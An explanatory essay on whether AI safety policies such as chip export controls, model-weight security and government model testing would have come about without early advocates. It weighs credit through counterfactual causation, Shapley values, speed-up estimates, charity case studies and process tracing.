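# Would mainstream institutions have filled AI safety gaps without early advocates?

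## What does it mean to say institutions would have acted anyway?

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, including catastrophes in which very many people die or humans lose control of the systems they build. Some of its work is technical. Much of the rest is policy: which countries may buy the chips that train powerful AI systems, how companies protect the finished systems from theft, and whether governments test them. A few researchers and funders made proposals on all three before late 2022, when OpenAI's ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. Governments and companies have since adopted measures of all three kinds, mostly for national security or business reasons. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much the early proposals influenced these measures.

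In February 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, which urged the US government to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. The Commerce Department announced such restrictions on 7 October 2022. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. They did not credit any think tank. The timing is consistent with CSET's proposal having worked, but also with officials restricting the machines without it, since their job is to keep military technology out of Chinese hands.

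A *gap* here is a safety task that seems necessary for a good outcome but that nobody with enough capacity is doing. *Early advocates* are the researchers, funders and officials, motivated mainly by concern about catastrophic AI risk, who pointed out a gap before most others did. *Mainstream institutions* are governments, security agencies, standards bodies and companies acting on their ordinary missions and interests.

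The definition of a gap says "seems" because people can disagree about whether anyone needs to do the task at all, and the silence of institutions can mislead them. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls making this mistake as a journalist in 2015. If AI were so dangerous, he reasoned then, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or have less reason to try. (He also now works for the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, which has funded many early advocates.)

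Motive is harder to identify, because advocates choose arguments to suit their readers. Flynn's paper argued from American competitiveness, national security and human rights, and nobody who read only that paper would guess at a worry about AI catastrophe. The officials of 2022 gave two of the same reasons. Counting CSET among the early advocates therefore rests on who founded and funded it, and the overlap in arguments does not show who persuaded whom.

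### Four meanings of "anyway"

Someone who says that a measure would have come anyway may be making any of four claims.

- It would have come at the same time. One reader replied to Matthews that the Australian government's move towards an AI safety institute "might have just happened anyway", since its statements dwelt on deepfake pornography and jobs.
- It would have come later. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thinks that AI will probably cause medium-sized harms on the way to very large ones, and that those harms should alert people without help from campaigners.
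- It would have come in a different form. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, predicted that if governments did not learn to measure AI, industry would most likely pay for measurement that suited its own commercial interests.
- It would never have come. Zabel and Muehlhauser, two staff members of Open Philanthropy writing in 2019, expected a shortage of the right specialists to leave some security problems in AI "under-addressed by default".

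If a measure would have come at the same time without the advocates, they had no effect on it, however early they spoke. If it would have come later, they achieved a speed-up, which is the time between the date it came and its default date, when it would have come without them. Nobody can observe a default date, so every speed-up is an estimate. Getting a safeguard two years earlier matters a great deal if a theft or an accident would have happened in those years, and hardly at all otherwise. Another of Matthews's readers granted that some of the movement's wins would have come anyway, but added that earlier is still better. Leicht doubts this, at least for binding law, arguing that campaigners who sought it before the harms were visible lost credibility and gave opponents a reason to organise.

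A difference in how institutions act is easy to miss because both versions can have the same name. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to set the objectives of AI measurement themselves and to keep the core data and tools in public hands. If industry had stepped in first, a historian would still find AI testing in the record, but different people would have chosen what to test. The advocates' contribution would then be to change the content of the testing, which a comparison of dates cannot show.

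The claim that institutions would never have acted is the strongest and the hardest to defend, because a sceptic can always propose a later date. Zabel and Muehlhauser did not go that far. They assumed that leading AI projects would want security staff, but doubted that enough security experts would be thinking about catastrophic risks. But some dangers have a deadline, and a safeguard that arrives after it is as good as none, so for those dangers the difference between "later" and "never" matters little in practice.

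The answer also depends on how narrowly one describes the measure. The US government did limit the sale of chipmaking machines, as CSET had proposed. But Flynn had advised against broad controls on the chips themselves until strict controls on the machines were in place, for fear that China would respond by building up its own industry, and the October 2022 rules covered chips and machines together. It is easy to believe that some new limit on semiconductor sales to China would have come anyway, but almost any change in who took part in the decision would have changed the exact rule, with its technical thresholds and date. Much apparent disagreement about influence comes from people describing the same measure more or less narrowly.

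### The three cases

Export controls on chips have the longest record. CSET sent the first version of its advice to the Commerce Department on 10 January 2019, in response to the department's own request for comments (Matheny, 2019, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*). The department acted on 7 October 2022.

Protecting AI models from theft largely means guarding their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Zabel and Muehlhauser warned in 2019 that states and other well-equipped attackers would target leading AI projects. The companies' response has no single date to compare with 2019, because firms tighten their security gradually and mostly out of public view.

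Government testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Whittlestone and Clark proposed in August 2021 that governments build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. The American and British governments acted in the autumn of 2023. The Federal Register published President Biden's executive order on AI on 1 November, and both governments founded their testing bodies at about the same time.

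### When the advocate is also the official

People move between the two groups that the definitions separate, advocates and institutions. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) in the files of Congress, Matheny directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, before becoming CSET's founding director. He later led White House policy on technology and national security, then became president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, in July 2022. The groups also overlap at companies. Clark co-wrote the testing proposal while at Anthropic, an AI developer whose own products such a scheme would measure.

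American law makes it easier than it is elsewhere for people from outside organisations to work in government. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk on government AI safety institutes, Rob Reich described how Stanford University lent him to the US government, where he worked full time from April to January. A statute allows outside bodies, often universities or foundations, to pay for people who become federal employees in the full legal sense. Reich, a political scientist, finds the arrangement strange and recalled an Australian who was baffled by it. Private money also funds fellowships. Lazzaro (2023), summarising a Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

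Suppose an official who has worried about AI catastrophe for ten years drafts a rule and defends it to colleagues on military grounds they already accept. The rule is the work of both an early advocate and a mainstream institution, so the question of what would have happened without the advocates has more than one reading. She would still be in the job with the same ideas if we removed only the paper she published before joining the government. If we removed her, the outcome would depend on what her replacement would have done. Zabel and Muehlhauser reasoned this way about a single post. They wrote that a security expert at an AI project could do a lot of good if they were better than whoever would otherwise fill the job, or quicker to grasp the full nature of the problem. An estimate of the advocates' effect on policy has to specify whether it removes the advocates or only their earlier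 work, but few people who argue about the subject say which they mean.

Some people are not clearly inside or outside institutions. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Segerie (2026) draws on his experience as co-founder of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, to describe a spectrum from employees of government testing institutes to people who campaign in public. In between he places organisations that deal with ministries and rarely address anyone else, and he says his own is largely one of these. A memo from such an organisation may reach a minister as the ministry's own advice.

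### What depends on the answer

Credit for past work affects who gets money. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* records a gift of $2.5 million to RAND, for its president to spend at his discretion. The foundation's stated reasons include his earlier work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House. Muehlhauser, who co-wrote the 2019 warning about security, recommended the gift. Such a record is a good reason for a grant if the work changed what the government did, but a weaker one if any competent person in the same posts would have brought about the same policies. The same question can be asked about whole causes. The reader who doubted the advocates' effect in Australia also suggested that effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which many of them came, would have done more good by staying with malaria nets and animal welfare.

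The other decision is which gaps to work on in the future. Few people can do this work. If they spend time on a gap that a ministry or company is about to fill, they only get it filled sooner and influence the content. They could spend that time on a gap that nobody else will fill. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated the demand for security experts focused on catastrophic risk at roughly 3 to 15 people. They thought it more likely than not that the number would pass 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would pass 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much worse. They had been looking for one such expert since February 2018 without success, partly because the best candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere.

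Those facts support two opposite readings. On one, a market that pays so well for security will train more people, and rich AI companies can outbid a foundation for them. On the other, the specialists will go where the prestige and pay are, and the unusual needs of AI projects will remain a low priority. Anyone choosing a career in 2019 had to bet on one reading years before the default date could be known. The two possible errors are not equally serious, because duplicating work wastes some effort, while leaving a gap for somebody else to fill may mean that nobody fills it.

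### Why both sides have reasons to overstate

Advocates have a reason to exaggerate their influence, because a history of victories attracts donors and recruits. They can also exaggerate without being dishonest, since a person who briefed a minister remembers the briefing but didn't see the other meetings where the minister heard the same idea. Segerie estimates that 70 per cent of what his organisation, CeSIA, does is invisible, such as private memos and letters to individual policymakers, and he describes its website as a showcase meant to build credentials. He opened his essay with a list of major outcomes in AI governance and insisted that they came from force of will, not luck. A reader who works in French AI policy objected that attribution is very hard to measure and that CeSIA probably hadn't caused the outcomes it took partial credit for. Segerie accepted that the list could flatter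 CeSIA and added a note that it had been absent from the vast majority of the relevant discussions. He stood by a shorter list of contributions that he said outsiders can check now or will soon be able to, such as particular amendments to an international reporting scheme for AI companies.

Selection makes the problem worse. Segerie reports a criticism from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns in public, that officials copy an adviser's wording only when they already find it acceptable. Segerie's own method supports the criticism, since he tells officials, among other things, that they can safely support a measure because another official document already frames it in those terms. An adviser who offers only what a ministry is ready to accept will have many successes, but a large share of them might have happened without the adviser.

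Critics of the advocates also have reasons to make the influence look large. If a billionaire's foundation slipped a rule into government, critics can attack the rule's origins without having to argue against its merits, and the story makes better news. Politico, as Lazzaro relayed it, described an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". In September 2024 a critic on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to Matheny that RAND had apparently played an "outsized role" in drafting Biden's executive order. Both complaints have some basis, since fellows did sit in those offices and, by the letter's account, Matheny had openly acknowledged that RAND helped the White House with the order. But paying a fellow's salary or helping with a draft is evidence of access, and critics have offered no more evidence than the advocates of what the office would have done with a different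 fellow, or the White House with a different draft.

Some of the people involved instead play down the advocates' influence. According to the same letter, a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Ben Buchanan, who joined the Biden administration under the law on outside appointments, told the Washington Examiner (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*) that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. One of Matthews's readers said that effective altruism has such a bad name in many places that its successes do better without the label. Not everyone in the field inflates its record, either. Leicht, who works at an AI policy think tank, wrote in December 2024 that the campaigning had not obviously made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

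Critics' own reporting sometimes contains evidence against a large effect. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* concerns the Horizon Institute, which started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The article also notes that national security hawks and effective altruists both tend to favour export controls. If the hawks wanted the controls for their own reasons, and had the votes and offices to get them, the controls may have been coming even without the fellows.

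## How should credit be counted when several groups pushed for the same measure?

The usual way to measure someone's effect on an outcome is to compare what happened with what would have happened without them. David Lewis built a theory of causation on this comparison in 1973. "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference," he wrote (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). On his theory, one event depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Sempere (2019) expresses the same test as a subtraction in *Shapley values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which an agent's impact is the value of the world with the agent minus its value without the agent.

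The test needs a way to decide what else changes when we imagine that someone had not acted. Lewis kept the past as it was until just before the event in question. This matters when two events have a common cause. Suppose that rivalry with China prompted both a think tank's advice on chip exports and the government's later rule. Because the rivalry came first, Lewis would keep it in place when we remove the advice, rather than infer that there would have been no rivalry either. The government might well still have issued the rule.

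Lewis also held that one event can cause another by making it much more likely, even if the second might have happened anyway. On this view, a campaign that raised the chance of a rule being adopted from 20 to 60 per cent would count as a cause of the rule.

### Where the simple test fails

Overdetermination is the main difficulty. If several assassins shoot a man at the same moment and each shot is enough to kill him, he would still have died if any one of them had not fired. The counterfactual test therefore gives each assassin a score of zero, although together they killed him. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about who caused what in such cases, and left them aside.

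Lewis gave more attention to cases in which one cause acts before another can, which philosophers call *preemption*. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger. The dictator would have died anyway, so by the simple test she made no difference. Lewis's answer was to look at the steps between her action and the death. Once her bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already given up, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on her. Something similar could happen if ministry officials drop their own draft when they see that an outside proposal is going ahead.

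The repair fails if the second process never stops. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. The breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's rock is also on its way. But without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken slightly later. In 2000 Lewis published a new theory in which causes influence whether, when and how an event occurs.

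That theory counts too many things as causes. Jonathan Bennett had already described a forest that would have burned in January if December rain had not delayed the fire until February. Common sense says that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. The same distinction applies to advocates who obtain a rule two years early, although they hasten an event instead of delaying it. They caused the rule to come early. Whether they also caused the rule itself is partly a question about words, and for most practical purposes the two years are what matter.

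Lewis's "how" is also useful. He imagined a major and a sergeant who shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who obey whoever ranks higher. If the sergeant had shouted something else, the soldiers would still have advanced. When a think tank and the defence ministry give a government the same advice, the think tank is in the sergeant's position if different advice from it would not have led to a different rule.

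### The Shapley value

Sempere objects that the simple test's scores can add up to more or less than the good actually done. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000, and a project that needs $2,000 will produce 15 units of good. Both give, and the project would have failed if either had not, so each can claim all 15 units, for a total of 30. The test gives too little credit in the case of Newton and Leibniz, who each get zero because each would have invented calculus without the other.

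He prefers the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups that produce something together. A participant's Shapley value is the amount the total rises when they join the group, averaged over every possible order in which the participants could join. Alice and Bob each get 7.5 units, and Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

Suppose a rule passes if security officials (S) act and there is also either pressure from advocates (A) or a shock (C), such as a well-publicised theft. All three were present and the rule passed. The simple test gives S a score of 1, because the rule could not have passed without the officials. It gives A and C 0 each, because the rule would still have passed if only one of them had been missing. To calculate the Shapley values, we need the six possible orders in which S, A and C could be added.

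| Order of arrival | Whose arrival makes the rule pass |
|---|---|
| S, A, C | A |
| S, C, A | C |
| A, S, C | S |
| A, C, S | S |
| C, S, A | S |
| C, A, S | S |

The officials complete the rule in four of the six possible orders of arrival, so their Shapley value is 2/3. The advocates and the shock each get 1/6. The three values add up to 1, which represents full credit for the rule.

Only the Shapley value has all four of the properties Sempere lists. The shares add up to the total, participants who contribute equally get equal shares, the order in which people acted makes no difference, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. He expected the property about order to be the most controversial, but defends it because people could otherwise claim more credit by waiting. Alice could wait until Bob had paid, then say that her $1,000 produced all 15 units.

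### Whom to count

The shares depend on which contributors are counted, and the method does not determine which ones should be. Crediting a shock serves no purpose because it is not a person. If we treat the shock as bound to happen, the officials get all the credit and the advocates get none under either method. If we suppose there was no shock, the rule needed both groups, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2 and the simple test gives each of them 1.

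Splitting a group also changes the result. If the officials belong to two agencies and both have to agree, the advocates' share falls from 1/6 to 1/12, though their work is the same. Sempere found this effect in an example where a charity's reminders raise the vaccination rate in an Indian state of 10 million people from 30 to 35 per cent, or 500,000 more people. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one body, but about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Someone could therefore make early advocates look unimportant by counting every office that had to sign the rule as a separate group.

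In the replies to his post, Sempere accepted that choosing whom to count was harder than he had first thought. He was persuaded by an example in which a bus driver drives off a cliff, and Superman catches the bus and delivers the passengers early. Both were necessary for the early arrival, so the driver gets half the credit. Sempere concluded that some participants should be left out, perhaps those with very different aims. That rule would be awkward for AI policy, because officials who restrict chips for military reasons plainly helped to produce the result, even though their aims differ from those of advocates who fear a catastrophe.

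Another problem with the Shapley value is that it doesn't depend on what each participant actually did. Sempere adapts a case in which the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays $1 million for bed nets. If it had not, Britain's aid department would have paid $500,000, which it could not have spent on anything else. The simple test credits the AMF with $500,000 and the department with nothing. The Shapley values are $750,000 and $250,000. So the department gets a quarter of the credit for nets it did not buy, because it was ready to buy some. The department is like the assassin who held his fire, whom nobody would call the killer. Likewise, in the example of the rule, the advocates and the shock get 1/6 each even if the minister had the advocates' memo on her desk and never heard about the theft.

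### Dividing praise and deciding what to do

The two methods answer different questions. The Shapley value suits someone dividing a prize among those who produced a result, because the shares add up to the whole prize. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign needs to compare what will happen with it and without it. Suppose the officials are ready to act, and there is a 60 per cent chance that a shock will come in time. The campaign raises the chance of the rule from 60 to 100 per cent, so it is worth 0.4 of a rule, whereas the simple test gives 0 in hindsight and the Shapley value is 1/6. If the shock then comes, the campaign will have made no difference, but funding it may still have been the right decision.

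Readers of Sempere's post objected to using Shapley values for decisions. In one objection, Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project that yields 15 units, and Alice could put hers into another project that yields 10 with her money alone. Her share of the joint project would be 7.5, so a simple use of the Shapley value favors the other one. But because Bob's money is already spent, her $1,000 would add all 15 units to the joint project, and she should join him. The reader suggested treating settled decisions as background and keeping the Shapley value for decisions that are still open. Another reader thought the method was not at fault, because this was simply the correct way to apply it.

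A second example is closer to the choices that AI advocates face. A donor has $5,000 to give to one of two projects. The larger project would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9 per cent certain to fund it, and a second $5,000 would add nothing. The smaller project would save one life, and nobody else will fund it. If the donor pays for half of the larger project, her Shapley share is 1.5 lives, compared with 1 for the smaller project. But her money would save one additional life at the smaller project and almost certainly none at the larger one.

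The simple test can also discourage every group from acting. Forum users have argued about three teams that are each considering work on a vaccine, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. If the other two are certain to try, a third team makes a difference only when both of them fail and it succeeds, which happens 12.5 per cent of the time. Three teams that all reason this way may all decide not to try, although together they would have had an 87.5 per cent chance of success. The reply was that 12.5 per cent is the wrong number in that case, because it assumes that the others will try. This is correct, but a team still doesn't know what to assume about others making the same calculation. If the teams share a goal, their best option is to talk to each other and agree on how many should try. Large funders seldom make the last decision, because other funders watch what they do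 and adjust.

Sempere outlines a proof in *Shapley values II* (2020) that no method of dividing credit can have every desirable property, much as Kenneth Arrow proved for voting systems. He suggests that people decide which defects they can accept. The AI policy decisions at issue are mostly about where to send money and people next, so the defects of the Shapley value are the more serious ones here.

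### Counting in years

In the examples so far a rule either passes or doesn't. The commoner possibility in politics is that it would have passed later, and a model of the advocates' effect can allow for that:

*value of the advocates' work = expected years gained × benefit per year + value of any change of content*

The years gained are the speed-up. The model gives a probability to each of several possible default dates. Take an invented measure and look at the first ten years after it came into force. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it would have come on the same date without the advocates, a 50 per cent chance that it would have come two years later, and a 20 per cent chance that it would never have come. The expected speed-up is:

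0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 years

The expected speed-up is three years, so the advocates deserve 30 per cent of the credit they would get if all ten years were attributed to them. Two of the three years come from the 20 per cent chance that the measure would never have come without them. If the probabilities are instead 45 per cent for no delay, 50 per cent for a two-year delay and 5 per cent for never, the expected speed-up is 1.5 years and the credit is 15 per cent. Two people who agree that a two-year delay was the most likely outcome could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of two, only because one puts the chance of "never" at 20 per cent and the other at 5.

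Credit also depends on the length of the window, so a percentage means little without the number of years it covers. Over twenty years, the first set of probabilities gives a speed-up of 5 years, or 25 per cent of the naive credit. Over five years, it gives a speed-up of 2 years, or 40 per cent.

### When the danger comes

Multiplying years by a benefit per year is accurate only if every year is worth the same. That is roughly true of a measure against air pollution but not of one against the theft of an AI model. Suppose one serious theft will be attempted in the ten-year window and the measure would stop it. The advocates made the difference if, without them, the measure would still have been missing on the day of the attempt.

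| | 30% same date, 50% two years later, 20% never | 45% same date, 50% two years later, 5% never |
|---|---|---|
| Expected speed-up over ten years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Chance that the measure would be missing in years 1 and 2 | 70% | 55% |
| Chance that the measure would be missing in years 3 to 10 | 20% | 5% |

With the first set of probabilities, there is a 70 per cent chance that the advocates prevented a theft attempted in the second year, and a 20 per cent chance that they prevented one attempted in the sixth. If the attempt is equally likely in every year, the average is 30 per cent, the same as before, so the simple formula is right. If the attempt falls within the interval the advocates gained, the formula understates their effect by more than half with the first set of probabilities and by more than two thirds with the second.

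The error can also go the other way. Many people who worry about AI expect the worst dangers to come from systems more capable than today's. If the danger is negligible for the first five years of the window, a two-year speed-up at the start prevents nothing, and the advocates' work has value only because of the chance that the measure would never have come without them. An early start may still help if an institution needs years of practice to do the job well. The benefit in year six then depends on how long the institution has existed, and the model should include that effect.

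The last term covers changes to the measure's content. Suppose that without the advocates the measure would have delivered only 80 per cent of the benefit each year, and that the difference would have lasted. The advocates then get credit for a fifth of the benefit in every year after the default date. In the first example, this adds the equivalent of 1.4 years to the original 3. The term can be negative if advocates hurried through a worse rule than officials would have written by themselves.

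All these probabilities are invented. Estimating real ones requires evidence about what officials were already planning. The few people who have tried to estimate how much advocacy sped up a measure have mostly worked on charitable campaigns.

### Lead in paint

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity that campaigns against lead in paint, chose Malawi as its first country. Malawi already had a mandatory limit but had never enforced it. In late 2020, LEEP tested the main paint brands on the market, found high levels of lead, and showed the results to the Malawi Bureau of Standards, which promised to begin enforcing the limit.

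LEEP (2021) then estimated the value of its campaign, assuming that regulation would take effect after one year with the campaign and after nine years without it. On that assumption, the programme prevents the loss of one year of healthy life, or an equivalent loss of income, for every $14 spent, with a 90 per cent interval from $6 to $47. In a later summary of the same model, LEEP (2022) says that the campaign brought regulation forward, since Malawi would probably have regulated lead paint eventually. The yearly benefit in the model rises to a peak and then tapers off as the regulation that would have come anyway begins to have an effect.

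LEEP had three pieces of evidence for a long delay. The Bureau said it had not known there was lead in the country's paint, and it indicated that it would not act without proof of a problem. LEEP also knew of nobody else working on lead paint in Malawi. These are good reasons to think enforcement was not about to begin, but they don't support an estimate of eight years over one of four or twelve, and LEEP's document calls the figure "a guess."

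The cost estimate changes less than proportionally with the guessed speed-up. Halving the speed-up to four years raises the cost from $14 to $21 rather than doubling it, partly because the model counts the government's enforcement costs only for the years gained, so those costs fall too. A speed-up of five years gives $18, and twelve years gives $12. Paint's share of lead exposure in Malawi matters more. LEEP assumed 20 per cent, and if the true share were 5 per cent the cost would be $48. Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low and middle income countries* puts paint at about 7.5 per cent of the economic burden of lead, with an interval from 2 to 15 per cent.

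Malawi is also an unusually easy case for assigning credit. The Bureau's Director of Testing confirmed that it had acted because of LEEP's study. He was speaking to the charity, which had an interest in the answer, but few advocates of AI policy can point to an official who has said as much. LEEP also knew of no second group, shock or rival proposal that might also have caused the result.

LEEP has since built a larger model of its programmes in 13 countries, with an average cost of $4.49 and an interval from $0.78 to $12.93. LEEP describes the model as mostly predictive, because enforcement had not yet begun in most of the countries, and says the input ranges come from its team's intuition. LEEP's *2025 in Review* reports that it had paint programmes in 40 countries by the end of 2025, and that major donors increasingly agree that lead poisoning matters. If other organisations are now ready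 to do the work, the default date in the next country may be closer than it was in Malawi, and each new success may bring a smaller speed-up. However, some of those organisations may be interested because of LEEP, and a model that treats each country separately would miss that part of LEEP's effect.

Rethink Priorities avoids the question of credit by estimating the value of faster progress, whoever causes it. It estimates that doubling the speed at which poorer countries ban lead paint could spare 31 to 101 million children from exposure over the next 100 years. This helps a funder decide whether faster bans are worth funding. To decide whether a particular campaign can speed up a ban, the funder also needs to know when the ban would have happened without it. The Happier Lives Institute (2025), evaluating a project to remove lead from cosmetics in Ghana, includes a section on when lead levels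 would have fallen anyway.

### Pledges on animal welfare

Corporate campaigns for farm animals look more like AI policy, because several charities press the same companies, as do customers and competitors. The charities ask firms to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens or to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* covers the commitments that all charities won in all countries from 2005 to the end of 2018. The range in its title is a subjective 90 per cent interval, with an upper bound about 13 times the lower. The estimate leaves out indirect effects, which the author thought could be more important.

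Counting the charities' effect as a group avoids having to divide the credit among them, but the count still has to allow for what companies would have done anyway. If a supermarket would have given up cages five years later without any pressure, the campaigners can claim credit for only five years of cage-free housing. The hens also gain nothing until the company keeps its promise, and that date is harder to establish than the date of the promise.

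Even a perfect figure for those years would be an average over past campaigns, but a donor wants to know how much good the next campaign would do. Open Philanthropy has judged that the next dollar spent on farm animal welfare does about a fifth as much good as the average dollar in that estimate.

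## What evidence separates speeding a measure up from merely proposing it first?

The fact that advocates proposed a measure years before a government adopted it is weak evidence that they sped it up, although people who claim a large speed-up usually rely on it. Nearly every measure has an earlier proposal. Workable ideas for major changes take years or decades to develop, according to Cairney's *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018), a review of research on how ideas become policy. Advocates also propose far more than governments adopt, so some of their proposals would match later policy even if no official had read them.

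Learning more requires finding out what happened between the proposal and the decision. Political scientists call this *process tracing*. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) describes it as the systematic examination of evidence chosen for its bearing on a hypothesis, often about a sequence of events.

### Testing each step

Suppose the hypothesis is that a think tank's memo led to a rule through three links: an official read the memo, she put its main idea into a draft, and the draft became the rule. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, advises testing each link and every longer connection between the chain's parts, which makes six claims to test here. If the draft turns out to be older than the memo, the second link fails, even though the memo came before the rule.

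Van Evera judges each piece of evidence by how sure we would be to find it if the claim were true and how hard it would be to explain if the claim were false. A *hoop test* looks for evidence that must be there if the claim is true. His example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If he was elsewhere he is innocent, but his presence doesn't make him guilty. Whether advocates proposed a measure before officials made up their minds is also a hoop test. Advocates who wrote afterward cannot have persuaded them, but writing earlier doesn't show that they did, because many other people also wrote earlier.

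A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a suspect holding a smoking gun moments after a shooting. In policy, it could be an email in which the responsible official tells a colleague that the memo changed her mind. Not finding such an email wouldn't disprove the claim, because she may have changed her mind without writing it down. A few tests are decisive both ways, like a security camera that records a bank robber's face. Most evidence isn't decisive either way, and Van Evera calls it a "straw in the wind".

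Missing records are hard to interpret because it is often unclear whether an event would have left any. Some historians think American leaders conspired to start the 1898 war with Spain in order to seize the Philippines. Others reply that no diary, private letter or official archive mentions a plot. Defenders of the theory answer that good conspirators leave no records, so the dispute is about how likely a conspiracy was to leave one. Van Evera also notes that historians agree Hitler ordered the Holocaust, although no written order exists. When the Commerce Department announced its chip rules in 2022 without crediting a think tank, the omission was only weak evidence that think tanks had no influence, because an agency has little reason to share credit in a press release.

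The strength of a test depends on what the investigator already knows. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a savage blow has killed a racehorse's trainer. One suspect's timid character clears him if a timid man could never strike such a blow, but not if a timid man would merely be unlikely to. Mahoney adds that doubt about such generalizations turns hoop tests and smoking-gun tests into straws in the wind.

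Holmes solves the case largely by eliminating the human suspects, which leaves the horse. Elimination is less reliable in politics because several causes can act together. In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorsed work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. Even if a defence ministry is shown to have wanted a rule, advocates may still have affected when it came.

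### Evidence about AI policy

Distinctive wording is the most concrete evidence an outsider is likely to find. A think tank and a government office can easily have the same broad idea, but they are less likely to choose the same odd number or unusual definition by chance. An investigator still has to check whether both took it from an industry standard, or whether the think tank took it from officials during a consultation. Even clear copying is mainly evidence about a rule's content rather than its timing. An office that has already decided to issue a rule may borrow a threshold from whatever paper is at hand, and the rule would then have come out at about the same time without the paper.

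If someone moved from an advocacy group into the office that wrote a rule, the move is evidence of access, as a paid fellowship would be. To tell whether she sped up the rule, we need to know when the office began work on it. Her move is weak evidence of that if she inherited a half-finished draft, and much stronger evidence if her colleagues had rejected the idea before she arrived and began drafting a few months afterwards.

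Officials who were not allies of the advocates can say what the office was planning before the advocates appeared. Asking them about those plans is better than asking whether the advocates "mattered", because other people can check the answer. Participants also know things that outsiders would not guess. In 1969, political scientists widely blamed apathy for low political participation among black people in the rural Deep South, while Van Evera suspected that participation depended on the skill of local organisers. Community leaders told him that people were afraid of white coercion, and further investigation supported this explanation. He treats such interviews as a source of hypotheses that the investigator then has to test.

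Dated drafts can show whether work on a measure began before a shock, such as a theft or a rival's breakthrough. If it did, the shock may have sped the work up but cannot have started it. Public concern does not always move officials either. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises a study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, in which public attention to AI led congressional attention when people discussed the economy, but not when they discussed ethics.

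The closest thing to an experiment is to compare cases with and without the advocates, using places where they were absent or times when they lost access. If a similar country adopted the same measure at the same time with no advocates of its own, the measure would probably have come at about the same time without them. The comparison fails if the second country copied the first, since the advocates may then have influenced both. Loss of access is also ambiguous. If a programme survives after its early advocates leave, it evidently has other support by then, but the advocates may have won that support. If the programme collapses, the institution probably had little interest of its own.

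### A worked update

In the same addendum, Collier recommends Bayesian methods, which treat the strength of a test as a matter of degree. The investigator estimates how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Take an invented case. An analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that advocates mattered to a rule. She then finds in it a distinctive threshold from their paper. She puts the probability of such a match at 0.6 if they mattered and 0.2 if they did not. Her new estimate is:

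(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%

The match was three times as likely if the advocates mattered, so it raises the odds from even to 3 to 1. The same evidence would move a sceptic from 20 per cent to 43 per cent. The table gives the result for other invented findings, each considered alone and starting from 50 per cent.

| Finding | Probability if advocates mattered | Probability if they did not | New estimate |
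|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive threshold with no other known source | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| The same threshold, which an industry standard also contains | 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| No matching threshold | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Advocates proposed the measure first | 1.0 | 0.95 | 51% |

The last row quantifies how weak the argument from order is. Early advocates would almost certainly have proposed the measure first whether or not they sped it up, so the fact that they came first hardly changes the estimate.

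The analyst also has to decide what "mattered" means. If the claim is that advocates sped up the rule, the probability of a match when the claim is false should be higher than 0.2, because officials who were going to act anyway might still have borrowed the number. If that probability is 0.4, the new estimate is only 60 per cent, and the speed-up model should use this lower figure.

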